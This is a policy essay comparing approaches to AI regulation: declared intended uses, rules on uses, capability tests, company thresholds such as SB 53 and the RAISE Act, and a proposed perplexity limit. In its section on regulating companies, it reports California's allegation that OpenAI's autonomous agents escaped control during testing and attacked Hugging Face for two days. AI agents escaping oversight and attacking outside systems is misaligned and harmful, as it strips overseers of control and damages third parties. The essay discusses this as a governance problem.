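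The freedom to prescribe off-label is harder to carry over to AI. Doctors can lose their licence, can be sued for negligence and are supposed to act for the patient. An insurer that runs the depression model on callers can also depart from the maker's purpose, but it has no duty to act in the callers' interests. Even doctors use drugs without good evidence about 15% of the time, so a declaration that binds only the AI developer is unlikely to keep its customers to the declared use.

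Drugs are also much easier to control after sale. A pharmacist can't copy a pill for free or turn it into a different drug, and regulators can stop the factory's shipments. Makers can keep similar control over AI devices if they don't release the model. Fibresolve runs in the cloud, so hospitals can't retrain it and IMVARIA can replace it for everyone. If IMVARIA published the weights, anyone could retrain the software for another disease without following the plan, and the FDA would have to find each new seller separately.

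## Would regulating uses, capabilities or companies work better?

American drug law holds the seller to a declared use but leaves doctors mostly free to prescribe the drug for other uses. Some people would do the reverse for AI, regulating whoever applies a model and putting few rules on its developer. Others would base a developer's duties on what its model can do or on the company's size. Two cases show how these approaches differ. In one, an insurer wants to run the hospital's depression model on its callers. In the other, a model built to write software turns out to be able to attack browsers.

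### Regulating uses

The best-known argument for regulating uses comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link. A language model can write a persuasive one, but its text is that of an ordinary email. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns general laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be at the points of attack, using tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

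The depression model fits this argument, since the insurer's use is harmful only because of its setting. A law could forbid insurers from basing premiums on predicted illness, whichever model made the prediction.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, passed in the United States in 2008, regulates uses. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, and bars employers from using it in hiring. These bans apply regardless of why a laboratory collected the DNA. But the act doesn't cover life insurance, and it wouldn't stop an insurer from guessing at illness from a person's voice, because a voice isn't genetic information. Legislators who regulate uses have to name the ones they forbid, and they tend to name those that worry people at the time.

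Many investors and developers also want the law to focus on uses. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, argues that governments should punish harmful uses and leave model development alone, partly because start-ups can't afford large compliance departments. IBM told the US Senate in 2023 that the strictest rules should apply to the riskiest uses. Both companies would have fewer duties under such a law, though that doesn't make them wrong. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024. Before starting training, developers of the most expensive models would have had to write a safety protocol and create a way to shut the model down. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether anyone would deploy a system in a high-risk setting.

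Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, goes further, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. That argument has become stronger since, because an agent that finds a flaw, writes the attack and runs it has far more context than a model that drafts one email. The agent still may not know whether the target's owner gave permission, which is often the only difference between a security test and a crime.

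The main weakness of regulating uses is that an authority has to find the user. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that rely heavily on automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found published audits from 18 of the 391 employers it checked. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its tool. Outsiders can't tell which employers judged honestly.

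Some users are also abroad, anonymous or unable to pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that developers, who profit from good uses, ought morally to bear some of the cost of bad ones, and that the law has no way to make them do so. They suggest, among other remedies, requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, which would return part of the work of policing misuse to developers.

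In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, argued that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping those models from people who would misuse them. But they are also wary of people who treat existing professions and organisations as fixed, citing bans on AI legal advice as an example. If a legislature regulates uses one at a time, every profession that wants AI restricted in its own field will lobby it.

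### Regulating capabilities

Under a capability rule, a developer's duties depend on how its model performs in tests. AI companies devised this method themselves in their safety frameworks. The developer names a dangerous ability, decides how to test for it, and commits in advance to safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and filters against weapons questions. Its reason, which didn't depend on the model's intended uses, was that it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon.

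However, a company can rewrite its own framework. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks and reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies this method more strictly to models with systemic risk. A signatory must define levels of risk by what the model can do, test the model, and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must finish its risk framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which can fall in the middle of the training run. The report also describes how the company expects people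 to use the model, but this is only one piece of evidence and doesn't limit anybody. Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only this chapter, but the AI Act's own duties on systemic risk apply to both.

Capability rules deal best with the software-writing model that can attack browsers, since a test can reveal the ability whatever the developer intended. But someone has to think of the test and make it hard enough, and developers don't always want to know what it would show. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a company builds the strongest possible attack around its own model, it may have to admit that it is releasing a hacking tool and can't prevent people from using it that way. They therefore want outsiders to lead the testing.

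Capability rules don't help against the insurer, because the depression model can't make a weapon or escape human control, and it would pass every test in the EU's chapter.

### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and published the company's scores, even though competitors can use them to see where OpenAI stands.

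Perplexity is, in effect, the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Say a model gives three correct tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/16. Because there are three tokens, its perplexity is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5, and its loss is 0.92.

OpenAI takes the measurement on its own internal source code, as Cornelißen explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

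| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The model behind the first ChatGPT and one that can produce new mathematics thus differ by only about half an option, so a limit would need careful measurement.

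Such a limit would take effect before training. Loss is one of the few things a developer can forecast from small trial runs, so the developer could see that a planned run would end below 0.70 and not start it. Like a declaration of intended uses, the limit would commit the developer before the model exists, but it would cover how strong the model will be and leave open what the model is for.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve. He offered to work on shared measures but objected, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks such as programming and science problems. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping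 Point* (2026) reports his figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. Kaplan argues that if companies capped only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

OpenAI's history supports him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company's published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, except for the larger GPT-4.5.

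Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. It covers 19 reasoning models with public weights, released over 18 months, and predicts each one's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its release date and its perplexity after pretraining. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best models with public weights. Ivanov doubts one can assume that the leading companies' models behave the same way. If they do, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress, which would still be a large effect for a limit on one number.

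Companies could also game a perplexity score. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is otherwise. A subtler trick might be hard to spot. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that, even without tricks, the more accurate model doesn't always have the lower perplexity. A model that always ranks the right token first, but gives it a probability of only 40%, has a perplexity of 2.5. One that gives the right token a probability of 90% nine times out of ten, and 10% the tenth time, has a perplexity of 1.4 but makes more mistakes.

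It is also unclear who should do the measuring. Each company tests on its own private code and splits text into tokens in its own way, so nobody can compare the scores directly. A shared test set would make the scores comparable until its text ended up in a company's training data. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan would place evaluators inside the companies and add independent testers.

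I think perplexity is more useful as a warning than as a limit. A developer can honestly forecast it, and a steep fall gives an authority reason to prepare harder tests. But as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when OpenAI published its scores, nobody foresaw which abilities would arrive at which score. A cap at 0.70 would limit models' overall ability, but nobody could know which dangerous ability it had prevented.

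### Regulating companies

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for regulating companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply special rules to firms based on features such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Training computation becomes a less useful measure for regulators as companies improve their models in other ways, and some dangers come from the company as a whole, such as careless security around its weights or the use of untested models in its own research. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's controls as well as its loans. Small firms and universities would be exempt without having to prove anything about their models.

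California's SB 53 is partly a rule of this kind. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on those whose yearly revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

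SB 53 also requires a declaration of intended uses. When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a report that states the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The law does not limit customers to those uses or require the developer to decide on them before training.

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act drops that ban and closely follows California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December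 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them. The California Attorney General's Office stated in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was still monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws.

The penalties are small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and far less for the largest companies. New York's act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

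California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a company's own conduct matters. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The Rupture Brief reports an allegation that OpenAI lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, and that in July hundreds of them escaped and attacked Hugging Face for more than two days. The state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet, but the alleged harm came from OpenAI's own tests, so a law on customers' uses wouldn't have covered it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*,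 had complained that many proposals fail to address the difficulty of creating powerful AI safely in the first place.

A company rule is weak because a company's size doesn't always match the danger of its models. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following year but had no product to sell, so it fell outside a revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold might have covered it. A revenue threshold can also miss foreign developers that publish strong models but have modest revenue. Conversely, a hospital group may well take in more than $500 million a year, but its depression model needs a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 places no requirements on selling it.

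### The four approaches compared

The table sets these approaches beside a binding declaration before training, roughly as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose it.

| Question | Declared uses | Rules on uses | Rules on capabilities | Rules on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does the rule act? | Before training, and when the model changes hands | When somebody applies the model | When there is a model to test; a perplexity limit acts before training | All the time, once the company passes the threshold |
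| What does an authority need to know? | What the model is for, and whether later uses match | Who is using a model on whom | What the model can do in skilled hands | How big the company is, and whether it keeps its own rules |
| Does it reach open models? | On paper, but copies are hard to trace | Yes, if the authority can find the user | Only until the developer publishes the weights | It reaches the developer, but not people who download the model |
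| Does it catch unintended abilities? | No, unless the developer also promises tests | Only after somebody misuses them | Yes, if the tests are good enough | Partly, through risk assessments and incident reports |
| Does it protect people from reuse of their data? | Yes, if the model's purpose has to fit the data's | Only from the uses it forbids | No | No |
| What does it cost small developers and researchers? | A lot, if it covers every model | Little, but small businesses that use AI pay instead | Little, if only the strongest models need tests | Almost nothing |

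Of these approaches, only requiring developers to declare uses gives much protection to the people whose data is in the training set. When the companies in Ireland planned to train on private messages that their agents had read, the new models' likely uses were harmless, their capabilities were ordinary, and the companies' size didn't matter. The objection was that people had written those messages for somebody else. Anyone who wants to replace purpose limitation with another approach has to either keep the existing rule for personal data or explain why that objection doesn't count.

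The "little" in the row on costs leaves out the burden that shifts from developers to users. If the law binds users, a shop with twelve employees has to understand how hiring law applies to software it can't inspect, while the developer that could inspect it has no duty.

### Where they combine and where they clash

Some laws already combine these approaches. SB 53 selects companies by computation and revenue, and requires them to assess dangerous capabilities and publish intended uses. The EU applies use rules to systems and capability rules to the largest models. Bans and declarations also complement each other. If the law bans pricing by predicted illness, the hospital doesn't have to exclude that use itself. Declared exclusions can help enforce a ban, because a company that hosts a model can monitor customers for the uses it has excluded.

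Capability tests can also lead to limits on use, as with Claude Mythos Preview. But fixing a model's purpose before training gives its developer another reason not to look for new abilities, because the developer would need permission again to offer them to anyone and may have to report them.

A perplexity limit conflicts with the idea behind use rules, which is that harm depends on context. It would hold back mathematics and medicine along with hacking because it doesn't distinguish between them, so someone who accepts that idea will think it restricts the wrong thing. Altman and Brockman could answer that a sufficiently capable system may do damage before any user has decided what to use it for, as California alleges OpenAI's agents did.

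The sharpest conflict is political. Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop models and to aim federal law at misuse. Rules on use would then replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Declaring intended uses could help developers under such a law, because a company that had declared its model "not for insurers" could cite that declaration if an insurer's customers sued.
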